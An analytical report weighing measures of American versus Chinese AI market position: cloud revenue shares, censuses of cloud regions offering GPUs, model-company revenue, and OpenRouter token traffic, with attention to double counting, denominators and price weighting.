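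The owner of a chip also does not determine whose model runs on it. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American leadership in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform on which to spread. When an American cloud company installs more Nvidia chips and customers use them to run Qwen or DeepSeek, both the US share of chips and the use of Chinese AI rise.

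## Use cloud revenue, cloud regions and model revenue

Revenue is closer to actual use than a count of installed chips, because a chip in storage earns nothing. American companies collect about 79% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, and Chinese companies about 10%. The gap in AI model revenue is similar: China's six leading AI firms earn roughly a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. However, a 2023 census of cloud regions with AI chips found more in China than in the United States.

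### From company accounts to cloud shares

Many of the cloud market shares that journalists quote come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm now owned by TechInsights. According to TechInsights' *Cloud Infrastructure Services*, Synergy tracks the revenue of more than 120 providers. It counts revenue from rented machines and storage, ready-made environments for building and running software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. A company's share is its revenue from these services divided by Synergy's estimate for the whole market.

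Companies don't report their revenue in exactly these categories, so researchers have to decide which part of it to count. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, puts the market at $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% in a year. Oracle's reported cloud revenue of $11.6 billion would be 7% of that, but Synergy gives Oracle only 4%. Google Cloud's $30.7 billion would be 18%, compared with Synergy's 16%. The shares probably differ because both companies' figures include finished software, such as accounting and office programs, which Synergy doesn't count. Counting all reported cloud revenue will overstate the share of any country whose companies report a lot of software as "cloud".

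The shares that Haranas lists add up to about 79% for American providers, 10% for seven Chinese providers and 1% for Germany's SAP. Smaller companies make up the remaining 10%. Six of the Chinese providers have "around 1 percent" each, so rounding alone could put the Chinese total anywhere from 7% to 13%.

These worldwide shares include China's large home market, where Chinese providers make most of their sales. TechInsights sells a breakdown by country, but without it an analyst can estimate shares outside China by assuming what percentage of their revenue Chinese providers earn abroad. If they earn 10% abroad, their sales at home are 9% of the world market. That leaves 91% for everywhere else, so Amazon's share outside China is 26 ÷ 91, or 29%. The table also shows the results if Chinese providers earn 30% of their revenue abroad.

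| Provider | Worldwide, Q3 2026 | Outside China, if Chinese providers earn 10% abroad | Outside China, if they earn 30% abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 29% | 28% |
| Microsoft | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Google | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Huawei | about 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Tencent | about 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| All listed US providers | about 79% | 87% | 85% |
| All listed Chinese providers | about 10% | 1% | 3% |

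The last two columns are estimates that assume American companies earn nothing in China, which is slightly wrong. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumptions. Even if Chinese providers earned half their revenue abroad, they would have only about 5% of the market outside China.

The US share is much smaller, at 44%, when spending is counted by where it takes place, according to ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site that reported Synergy's results. American providers must therefore earn at least 35 percentage points of their 79% in other countries. Those countries, including China, make up 56% of the market, so American companies hold at least 62% of the market outside the United States.

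News about one company's share can be misleading about its country's share. Amazon's share fell from 29% to 26% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* gives about 32% for 2021. Google gained three points over the same year, which offset Amazon's loss in the US total. Amazon's cloud sales still rose by 39%, but the market grew faster. Alibaba's share has stayed at around 4% for several years.

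### What a cloud dollar includes

Cloud revenue also comes from hosting websites, databases and payroll systems, and few companies disclose how much of it comes from AI. Alibaba is one that does, and Zhang (2026), in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, reports that Alibaba's AI-related products brought in $1.8 billion in a quarter when its cloud revenue was $7.1 billion, so AI accounted for about 25% of it.

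Knowing how much cloud revenue comes from AI could change the national comparison in either direction. American providers earn 89% of the two countries' combined cloud revenue. If AI made up a quarter of revenue at every provider, the American share of AI cloud revenue would also be 89%. If the Chinese portion stayed at a quarter, the American share would rise to 94% if AI made up half of American revenue, or fall to 80% if it made up an eighth. A general cloud ranking can also omit important AI providers. Haranas does not list ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, although GMT Eight's *Alibaba widens lead in China’s AI cloud* (2025) names it among Alibaba's main competitors in China's AI cloud market.

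Some cloud revenue comes from AI companies that use a cloud company's investment to buy its services. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. If a cloud company invests $1 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it all on renting that company's machines, cloud revenue rises by $1 billion without any purchase by an outside customer. The developer does use the chips, probably for training, but the revenue isn't evidence that other countries have adopted American AI.

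Revenue totals can also count the same dollar twice. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100 to use Claude, and Anthropic pays Amazon $40 of that for computing. Anthropic and Amazon together report $140 in revenue, though the law firm spent only $100. Synergy's ranking could now double-count in this way, because it includes Anthropic (2%) and OpenAI (about 1%) alongside the cloud companies that supply them. Revenue-sharing agreements create a similar problem. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* notes that Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, while OpenAI must pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030.

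Correcting for these problems barely changes the US share of the cloud market. Leaving out Anthropic and OpenAI as providers lowers it from 79% to 78%. A stricter correction removes everything Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, which Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts at nearly $10 billion. This also gives 78%, because American companies earn most of the remaining revenue.

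Double counting distorts the total much more when an analyst adds cloud revenue to model revenue. Anthropic's annualized spending on computing is close to $40 billion, and its annualized revenue is about $65 billion. The sum would count much of that $40 billion twice, once as Anthropic's revenue and again as its suppliers'. It is better to report cloud and model shares separately.

### Count the regions, then check the chips

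Counting cloud regions requires no financial data. The analyst lists every region each provider offers, assigns it to a country, and checks in the provider's customer interface which AI chips are available there. Customers have to choose a region when they rent a machine, so providers publish most of this information.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, used this method in October 2023. They covered Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and looked for five types of Nvidia GPU. The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the GPUs. China and the United States together had almost as many GPU regions (49) as the rest of the world (52).

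| Regions counted, October 2023 | United States | China | World | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cloud regions | 27 | 36 | 187 | 14% | 19% |
| With any of the five GPUs | 22 | 27 | 101 | 22% | 27% |
| With the A100 (launched in 2020) | 18 | 9 | 48 | 38% | 19% |
| With the H100 (launched in 2023) | 8 | 0 | 9 | 89% | 0% |

China leads in the first two rows, but the US share rises steeply as the chips get newer. Most of China's GPU regions offered the V100, a 2017 model that US export controls did not cover. The only H100 region outside the United States was in the Netherlands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues used this pattern to divide the world into three groups. "Compute North" countries have chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries have older ones better suited to running trained models, and "Compute Desert" countries have no public cloud AI chips. Thirteen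 of the 30 countries with GPUs offered nothing newer than the V100.

Export controls explain China's lack of H100s, but not why most other countries also had older chips. One possible reason is that new GPUs reach the American market first and spread from there. Another is that early demand came from American developers, and large clusters then attracted more investment to the same places.

The later study by Hawkins and colleagues applied the same method to nine providers with about 70% of the world market. They found 225 regions, 132 of which had AI accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. The second census added three providers, so the increase from 101 to 132 regions with accelerators is not a growth rate.

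These totals assign regions to the country where the data centres are. Comparing American and Chinese companies abroad also requires sorting the regions by provider. In Malaysia, for example, the 2023 census found one region, presumably Alibaba's, since Alibaba Cloud had opened a data centre there years earlier. By August 2026, Amazon and Microsoft had also announced or opened regions in the country, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). The same review reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft operate in Singapore, South Korea and India, and operate or plan regions in Indonesia.

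American providers are therefore well established in Asian markets close to China. An exact score for late 2026 would require a new census that uses each company's current list of regions and separates open regions from announced ones. It should also include Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, because the 2023 census counted only Nvidia GPUs and would have missed a Huawei region that ran entirely on Ascends.

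Even an up-to-date count of cloud regions gives each one the same weight, though one may have a few hundred GPUs and another tens of thousands. Cloud companies keep the numbers secret. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud companies, and none would or could provide figures. The experts generally agreed that American regions had more GPUs of any given type than regions elsewhere.

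Giving every cloud region equal weight can be badly misleading, as two very large data centres show. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. If each site counted as one region, China and the United States would have 50% each. Weighted by capacity, the United States would have about 93% and China about 7%.

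Region counts are more useful for measuring availability. A bank that must keep its data in Indonesia needs a cloud region there and can't use a data centre in Tennessee instead, however large. The number of countries where a nation's companies offer AI chips is a reasonable measure of their reach, but a poor measure of how many customers they have there.

### Revenue from models and apps

Model companies' revenue helps show whose models customers are using, which cloud revenue doesn't. In *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026), Wu and Ho of Epoch AI compared six leading Chinese companies with the two American ones and estimated that the Chinese companies' combined AI revenue was about 10% of the American companies'. Zhang's summary gives each company's annualised revenue as of September 2026, usually calculated by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve.

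| Company | Country | Annualised AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | $65bn |
| OpenAI | United States | $40bn |
| ByteDance | China | about $4bn |
| Alibaba | China | about $2.4bn |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | about $1.8bn |
| Moonshot AI | China | about $1bn |
| DeepSeek | China | about $1bn |
| MiniMax | China | about $0.8bn |

The American companies earn $105 billion and the Chinese ones $11 billion, or about 10% as much. This is not China's share of world AI revenue, because a world total would also include Google, Microsoft, Tencent, Baidu and many others. The two groups' figures are also not fully comparable, since those for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to models, not all of their AI business.

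Rhodium Group, a US research firm, estimated $10.7 billion in annualized revenue for seven Chinese developers, according to Ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). This is weaker confirmation than a fully independent estimate would be, because Rhodium and Epoch AI probably rely on some of the same disclosures and press reports. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) shows that they have the same numbers for most of the firms. They disagree about DeepSeek, which Rhodium puts at only $500 million. Using that figure would lower the Chinese total to $10.5 billion and leave the ratio at 10%.

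Dates are a larger source of error, because Rhodium's Chinese figures come from different months between March and August 2026, when revenue was growing extremely fast. Zhipu's annualised revenue went from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). At that pace, revenue more than doubles in five months, so comparing a Chinese figure from March with an American one from August would make the gap look more than twice as large as it was. The estimates for ByteDance and Alibaba date from July and August, which limits the error in the total.

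### Why revenue understates Chinese use

Chinese companies charge less than American ones. A subscription to Zhipu's chatbot costs about 79 yuan ($12) a month, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. Prices for developers can also be much lower, so each dollar of Chinese revenue pays for more tokens. In an extreme case, Zhang cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that ByteDance's cloud unit, Volcano Engine, handled 49.5% of the tokens processed by language models on China's public clouds in 2025. Volcano Engine's revenue from selling access to models that year was only about $221 million.

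Revenue leaves out free use in both countries. About 6% of the people using MiniMax's apps in the first nine months of 2025 paid for them, compared with about 5% of ChatGPT's users that year. OpenAI spends $3.9 billion a year answering requests from free users. On this limited evidence, Chinese users are no less likely to pay, and lower prices probably explain more of the revenue gap than free use does.

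Advertising is harder to account for, because AI can increase a company's advertising sales without appearing in its AI revenue. Producers released about 128,000 short online dramas in China in the first quarter of 2026, and AI generated more than 95% of them. The producers buy advertisements on ByteDance's platforms to attract viewers. Zhang quotes an industry source who put this spending at up to 120 million yuan ($18 million) a day. A full year at that peak rate would total about $6.5 billion, more than the $4 billion listed for ByteDance in the table. American companies such as Google and Meta also use AI to sell advertising, so adding advertising revenue for China alone would instead bias the comparison in China's favor.

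Open-weight models create a different gap because customers may pay a company other than the developer. In August 2026, Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and offered the model on OpenRouter at half price. Twelve other companies were selling access to it within a day, and 26 within three weeks. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%, while total use of the model grew by 17%. Zhang also reports an estimate that only 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

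In China, some spending on models appears as cloud revenue. Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* reports that Chinese developers earn much of their income through cloud platforms and project contracts, while overseas rivals rely on subscriptions and direct API sales. To measure spending on Chinese models, an analyst should therefore add what other hosts charge for them to the developers' own model revenue, then subtract any fees those hosts pay the developers.

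Such fees are becoming more common. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot is reportedly seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google make from the model. Amazon agreed to share revenue with Zhipu when it added GLM-5.3 to its cloud in October. If these deals spread, Chinese AI revenue could rise sharply even if use of Chinese models does not increase.

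Despite these problems, revenue shows how much customers are willing to pay, unlike counts of users and tokens. If a firm pays $3 for a task that a Chinese model would do for $0.30, it must expect at least $2.70 of extra value from better answers, stronger security or less trouble. Cheaper models are easy to find, so the $105 billion that customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic is strong evidence that many of them expect this extra value.

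That inference is weaker inside China, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. A Chinese firm that buys from Alibaba has not necessarily rejected Claude. Revenue from countries where both American and Chinese models are sold would be a fairer test, but the company totals combine that revenue with domestic sales.

Revenue also helps pay for future capacity. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) puts China's spending on AI infrastructure at 15–20% of the American level, compared with 10% for model revenue. Revenue falls well short of investment plans in both countries. Chinese companies make up the difference mainly with bank loans and share sales, while the large American technology companies increasingly issue bonds.

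## Use token traffic on routing platforms

Routing platforms sell American and Chinese models to the same customers, so their traffic gives a fairer comparison than revenue totals that include each country's home market. OpenRouter, one such platform, publishes its figures daily. In the week to 6 December 2026, Chinese models processed at least 58% of its tokens and American models at least 9%, according to China National Radio's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026). However, American developers received slightly more requests than Chinese ones that week, and in the spring customers spent more than three times as much on American models as on Chinese ones.

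### What OpenRouter logs

OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the company that ran the model and the number of tokens for each request it passes on. According to OpenRouter's notes, its public rankings add input and output tokens together and leave out requests that customers keep private. The main chart lists the top nine models and combines the rest into one category.

The most detailed study of these logs is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It covers more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers saw only the logged details of requests, not their text.

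They assigned models to countries by developer, so Qwen counts as Chinese even when an American company runs it in Virginia. Their Chinese group also includes developers in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They assigned users by the account's billing location, because location data from the requests were often imprecise or anonymised. If the Indonesian firm with the contract app paid for its own account, its DeepSeek requests would count as Chinese by model and Indonesian by user. The requests would count as German by user if a German parent company paid the bill.

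### From 1.2% to more than half

In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues found that these models' share reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025 and averaged 13% over the year. Open models from elsewhere averaged 13.7%, and closed models from outside China averaged 70%. The remaining share, about 3%, presumably went to closed Chinese models.

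The study also ranks ten developers by tokens, but the caption doesn't mention that the ranking covers only open models. DeepSeek leads with 14.4 trillion tokens, OpenAI has 1.65 trillion, and Anthropic, which sells only closed models, is missing. Five Chinese developers have 69% of the ranking's 33.8 trillion tokens. Mistaking this for China's share of the platform would give a figure more than five times the 13% average. The ranking also includes TNG, a Munich consultancy that builds models out of DeepSeek's. Counting TNG's models as Chinese would raise the 69% to 72%.

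Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter in February 2026, at least among the most-used models. In *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, Gülen (2026) reported the 61% share and noted that one model, MiniMax M2.5, had processed 2.45 trillion tokens in a week. Chinese models did not hold the lead continuously from then on. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* counted thirty consecutive weeks of Chinese leadership up to 22 November, so the current run began only in late April.

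By July, Chinese models also accounted for most of the tokens that US companies used on OpenRouter. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of roughly 60% and a GuruFocus estimate of 63% for the first week of the month, up from less than 10% a year earlier. Minevich (2026), in *The AI 'death zone' is here*, gives 58% for mid-July and calls it a record. That can't be a record after a week at 63% unless the two counts cover different companies or models, so the evidence supports nothing more precise than "about 60%".

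Chinese customers can't account for most of the Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter. In July, Chinese models' share among American firms was about the same as their share of the whole platform, which Minevich puts at just over 60% that summer. However, the July figure covers only US companies' traffic on OpenRouter, and many US companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider.

The table continues the series through the autumn. The September row is from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, and the October row is from Chu (2026), *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. The source for the last week of November is Liu (2026), *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*.

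| Week in 2026 | All tokens | Leading Chinese models | Leading US models | Not assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 trillion | 61.2 trillion (48%) | 21.8 trillion (17%) | 35% |
| 5–11 October | 172 trillion | 86.7 trillion (50%) | 19.0 trillion (11%) | 39% |
| 16–22 November | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion (53%) | 19.2 trillion (9%) | 38% |
| 23–29 November | 252 trillion | 165.9 trillion (66%) | 18.3 trillion (7%) | 27% |
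| 30 November–6 December | 235 trillion | 135.4 trillion (58%) | 21.3 trillion (9%) | 33% |

American models' weekly traffic stayed at around 20 trillion tokens over these three months, while the platform's total nearly doubled. The leading Chinese models accounted for most of the growth.

### What is in the denominator?

The table includes the last column because the weekly reports assign only the nine or ten most-used models to a country. Hundreds of smaller models, many of them American, process the remaining tokens. February's 61% was China's share of the tokens processed by the ten most-used models, although Gülen presented it as a share of all tokens. Leaving out the smaller models still makes a large difference to China's share, as the latest week shows.

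| Count, 30 November–6 December 2026 | China | United States | Others or not assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, ten most-used models only | 86% | 14% | none |
| Tokens, all traffic | 58% | 9% | 33% |
| Text requests, all traffic | 44% | 47% | 9% |

In the middle row, China's true share could be from 58% to 91%, and the American share from 9% to 42%. China led in tokens that week even if every unassigned token went to an American model. A Chinese lead was not certain in September, when the leading Chinese models had 48%.

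Counting only the most-used models favours countries whose traffic is concentrated in a few models. China National Radio reports that Google received 17.6% of OpenRouter's requests in the latest week, more than any developer except DeepSeek and OpenAI. But no single Google model made the top ten by tokens, so the weekly headline figure counts none of Google's traffic. In the first week of December 2025, Liu found no Chinese model among the top nine, so the same method would have put China's share at 0%, though Chinese open models had averaged 13% over the preceding year.

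Counting nine models instead of ten can change the result. In Liu's figures for the last week of November, Chinese models processed 9.1 times as many tokens as American ones, while the ratio is 11.9 in EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026). Their Chinese totals are identical. EconoTimes' US total of 13.94 trillion equals Liu's total for the top two American models, but Liu also includes a third, with 4.33 trillion. EconoTimes apparently left out this model because it ranked tenth and they counted only the top nine.

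Growth rates have the same problem. Chu reports that Chinese models' tokens rose by 51% in the week to 11 October, when the whole platform grew by less than 4%. The leading Chinese models gained about 29 trillion tokens, and the unassigned group lost about 26 trillion. Some customers may have switched to Chinese models, but the count also rises when a Chinese model climbs from eleventh place to tenth, because all its existing tokens are then included.

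Other reports leave out closed models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that the Chinese share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. That is a reasonable measure of competition among open models, but not of China's share of all traffic on the platform, because it excludes every Claude model and most of OpenAI's and Google's.

Sometimes nobody outside the platform knows which country a model comes from. In late September, Space Bunny Alpha appeared on OpenRouter without a named developer and processed almost 14 trillion tokens in less than a week, according to *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (2026). Outside testers suspected MiniMax, but neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter confirmed it. The leading Chinese models processed 62.2 trillion tokens that week and the American ones 14.2 trillion, a ratio of 4.4. Adding the anonymous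 model to the Chinese side raises the ratio to 5.4, and adding it to the American side cuts it to 2.2. An analyst should count such a model in the total but list it separately until its developer comes forward.

### Why agents use so many tokens

American developers can lead in requests and trail in tokens because some requests are far longer than others. OpenRouter handled about 8.2 billion text requests in the latest week, up from about 1.1 billion a year earlier. Tokens rose from 6.2 trillion to 235 trillion over roughly the same period. Requests therefore grew about sevenfold, while the average request grew about fivefold, from 5,600 tokens to 29,000.

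Coding agents are probably the main reason. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent that works in steps has to send the earlier material again each time. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of code and instructions and takes 20 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens. Its first request contains 10,000 input tokens and its last contains 29,000. The 20 requests contain 390,000 in total, though the agent and the model produced only about 20,000 tokens of new material. A person would have to ask 780 questions of 500 tokens each to match that.

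Aubakirova and colleagues observed the start of this change. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by late that year. Programming requests often had more than 20,000 input tokens, while the average across all requests was about 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. Model companies often charge less for input they have recently processed, so repeated material also makes up a larger share of tokens than of spending.

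Long requests affect a national comparison only if they are more common for one country's models, which seems to be the case. DeepSeek's two leading models had 42% of the platform's tokens in the latest week, but DeepSeek as a whole had only 31% of requests. Its average request was therefore at least 38% longer than the platform's. Counting requests also has a weakness, because it gives a one-line translation as much weight as an agent's review of a whole program. It is best to report both token and request counts, and to treat a lead in only one as a lead in that kind of use.

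### Who uses a router, and who pays

OpenRouter's customers are not a random sample of AI users. A router is most useful to developers who want to compare models or cut costs. A bank with a large OpenAI contract needs one less, and people who use the ChatGPT app don't go through one. Yicai Global points out that the figures also exclude usage through model developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and models that companies run on their own machines.

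The excluded direct contracts and chat apps probably account for a great deal of American AI use, and the data also leave out the huge domestic market for Chinese models. Small open models are especially undercounted because their users often run them privately. Aubakirova and colleagues warn that the falling share of small models on OpenRouter doesn't prove that fewer people use them.

Free offers can raise token totals very quickly. In one week of October, the free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash processed 12.6 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as the week before. By early December the free version was no longer in the top ten, and the paid version was processing 4.6 trillion. American companies also offer free models. Nvidia's free Nemotron 3 Ultra accounted for about a fifth of the leading American models' tokens in the latest week, and xAI offered free models for part of 2025.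 Because OpenRouter lists free versions separately, an analyst can remove them from both sides, or at least show the result with and without them.

A few large customers may also move the totals. Tencent's Hy4 flash processed 26.6 trillion tokens in the last week of November. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* shows 8.6 trillion for the seven days to 7 December, a fall equal to about 7% of the platform's weekly traffic. It seems more plausible that an offer ended or that one or two big customers changed their settings than that thousands of developers independently dropped the model within days. The rankings don't identify customers, so outsiders can't confirm the cause.

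Recalculating the shares without the model with the most traffic is a useful test. That model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, processed 85.9 trillion tokens in the latest week. Without it, the leading Chinese models have 33% of the remaining traffic, the leading American ones have 14%, and the unassigned models have more than half. The Chinese lead among leading models remains but is much smaller.

Shares by user can also be wrong, because companies don't always pay from the country where they work. Singapore is the obvious place to check for errors, since Nvidia's customers also centralised their invoicing there. A Chinese company that wants Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China, has a reason to open its account through a Singaporean subsidiary. The study would then count the company as Singaporean, and its use of DeepSeek would look like a Chinese export.

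The language of requests provides a rough check on where users are. Simplified Chinese made up about 5% of tokens in the study and English 83%, which suggests that users in mainland China were not a large part of the platform in 2025. The check is weaker for programming, because a developer in Shenzhen may well prompt a coding agent in English. Continental totals are more reliable than national ones here, because reassigning a customer from Singapore to China would not change Asia's share of spending, which rose from about 13% to 31% over the study period.

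Some customers use OpenRouter only to route requests. They enter an access key from their own contract with a model company, which bills them directly. Aubakirova and colleagues left this traffic out of their cost figures. Customers with direct contracts are probably larger firms on average, so spending estimates based on OpenRouter's data may miss some of the most valuable business, and perhaps more of it for American models than for Chinese ones.

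### Weight the tokens by price

In June 2026, Chinese models on OpenRouter processed about 18 trillion tokens a week and American models about 5.5 trillion. China had 18 ÷ 23.5, or 77%, of the two countries' tokens. To convert this into a share of spending, let *C* and *U* stand for Chinese and American tokens, and let *r* be the average price of an American token divided by that of a Chinese one:

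**China's share of spending = *C* ÷ (*C* + *r* × *U*)**

If American tokens cost ten times as much, China's share of spending is 18 ÷ (18 + 55), or 25%. The two countries' spending is equal when *r* is 18 ÷ 5.5, or about 3.3. At any higher ratio, customers spend more on American models even though they use far more Chinese tokens.

| US price ÷ Chinese price | China's share of spending, June | China's share of spending, week to 6 December |
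|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 86% |
| 3.3 | 50% | 66% |
| 5 | 40% | 56% |
| 10 | 25% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 24% |

The December column covers the ten most-used models and has a break-even ratio of 6.4. The Chinese lead in tokens has grown so much since June that, at a price ratio of 5, the US share of spending would have fallen from more than half to less than half.

The actual ratio of American to Chinese token prices is harder to find than either country's token count. Minevich compares one cheap Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens, with one expensive American model, GPT-5.5 at $5.00, which is about 36 times as much. American traffic also includes Google's cheaper models and free ones such as Nemotron, and some Chinese models cost well over a dollar.

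Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) estimated spending on each developer's models by multiplying the developer's tokens by an average price based on the models its customers used. In the four weeks to mid-April, Chinese developers had 52% of tokens but about 22% of spending, while Anthropic alone had 12% of tokens and 46% of spending. Average prices work out at about $4.50 per million tokens for American models, five times the $0.90 for Chinese ones.

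Codesota is a small site, and its prices are estimates. Minevich also puts Anthropic at about 12% of tokens and roughly half of spending, but the two sets of figures are so similar that they may come from the same analysis.

April's ratio may not hold in December, because prices and the mix of models have changed. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60% between March and the summer as customers moved to cheaper Chinese models. OpenRouter charges around 5% of what customers spend, so the average price of a token must have fallen by about as much. If Chinese prices fell faster than American ones, the ratio is now above 5 and the American share of spending is higher than in the table's 5-to-1 row.

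More recent evidence covers only part of the platform. Liu reports that writing code to a given specification made up 16.2% of spending on OpenRouter in late November, and that seven of the ten models with the most spending on that task were non-Chinese. Customers were still paying for expensive models when they could have switched to cheaper ones with little effort. This supports the conclusion drawn from company revenue that many buyers expect better results from American models, at least for some of their work.

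### How much of the world's traffic is this?

A platform's figures can determine only a small part of the world share if most traffic goes elsewhere. Let *f* be the platform's fraction of world tokens, *s* a country's share on the platform, and *x* its share everywhere else:

**World share = *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *x***

If a platform carries 2% of the world's tokens and the Chinese share of its traffic is 60%, that traffic contributes 1.2 percentage points to the Chinese share of world tokens. The other 98% of tokens could all be Chinese or all be American, so the world share could be anything from 1.2% to 99.2%. With the same 60% share, a platform carrying 10% of world tokens narrows the range to between 6% and 96%, and one carrying 30% narrows it to between 18% and 88%. Any tighter estimate requires other data or an argument that users elsewhere behave like the platform's users.

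OpenRouter certainly handled only a small fraction of all token traffic in 2025. OpenAI reported that its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October of that year, or about 60 trillion a week. OpenRouter's total in late November was 7.2 trillion tokens a week, equal to 12% of OpenAI's API traffic.

OpenRouter has since grown much faster than the large companies have. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API traffic rose by 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, or about 323 trillion a week. OpenRouter processed 172 trillion tokens in the second week of October, more than half of Google's total.

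These totals give a rough ceiling on OpenRouter's share. Google's 323 trillion tokens, OpenRouter's 172 trillion and OpenAI's 60 trillion from the year before add up to 555 trillion, and OpenRouter's share of that is 31%. The sum double-counts requests that OpenRouter forwards to Google or OpenAI, and removing the duplicates could raise OpenRouter's share to a little over a third. But the sum also leaves out OpenAI's growth since 2025, Anthropic's API, the models that Microsoft and Amazon host, all chat apps, and use inside China, so OpenRouter's true share must be well below a third.

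For the share to have been as low as 2% in October, the world would have had to process about 8,600 trillion tokens a week, or 27 times Google's API traffic. That isn't impossible, given how much the sum leaves out, but 2% is no longer a safe assumption.

OpenRouter is small in dollar terms. Asplund estimates its revenue at $140 million a year as of July. If all of that came from the 5% fee, customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through the platform, or around 2.4% of the $116 billion a year that OpenAI, Anthropic and the six leading Chinese companies were earning a month or two later. OpenRouter has a larger share of the world's cheap tokens than of its spending, which is another reason not to apply the shares measured on OpenRouter to the whole market.

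Providers' own token totals belong in a national share only when both countries' main providers are included, for similar dates and with the same rule for counting tokens. Google's API processed 323 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as the leading Chinese models did on OpenRouter in the latest week. Adding that total to the American side and nothing to the Chinese side would cut China's share from 86% to 28%. This would be just as misleading as treating OpenRouter as the whole world, because Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek also have their own APIs.

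Other gateways offer a better check on whether OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Asplund distinguishes marketplaces such as OpenRouter from public gateways such as Vercel's and from gateways that companies like Kong install inside a customer's own network. Vercel mainly provides tools for building and hosting web applications, so its customers may choose its gateway more for convenience than for cheap tokens. A similar Chinese share on Vercel's gateway would be evidence that the shift extends beyond customers looking for low prices, while a much lower share would suggest that OpenRouter attracts customers who already prefer cheap models. The comparison should use the same week and the same way of counting. It can't cover private gateways, because only their owners see the traffic.

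### What easy switching reveals

Despite these problems, OpenRouter's data have advantages over chip counts and company accounts. They are public and free to reuse, so anyone can check a headline against the model list. They also register changes quickly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 appeared in mid-October and led the ranking in its first full week, months before annual accounts would show its effect on anyone's revenue.

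The data also show which models customers choose when they can easily switch. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz acknowledges that OpenRouter is only part of the AI economy, but values it because developers there can change models quickly and compare prices and performance every day. An American start-up on OpenRouter can choose Claude, GPT or DeepSeek by changing the model name in its requests. When such customers send most of their tokens to Chinese models, the reason is unlikely to be old contracts or a lack of alternatives. eWeek gives the example of Lindy AI, an AI assistant start-up that reportedly cut its costs of running models by 90% when it moved from Anthropic to DeepSeek.

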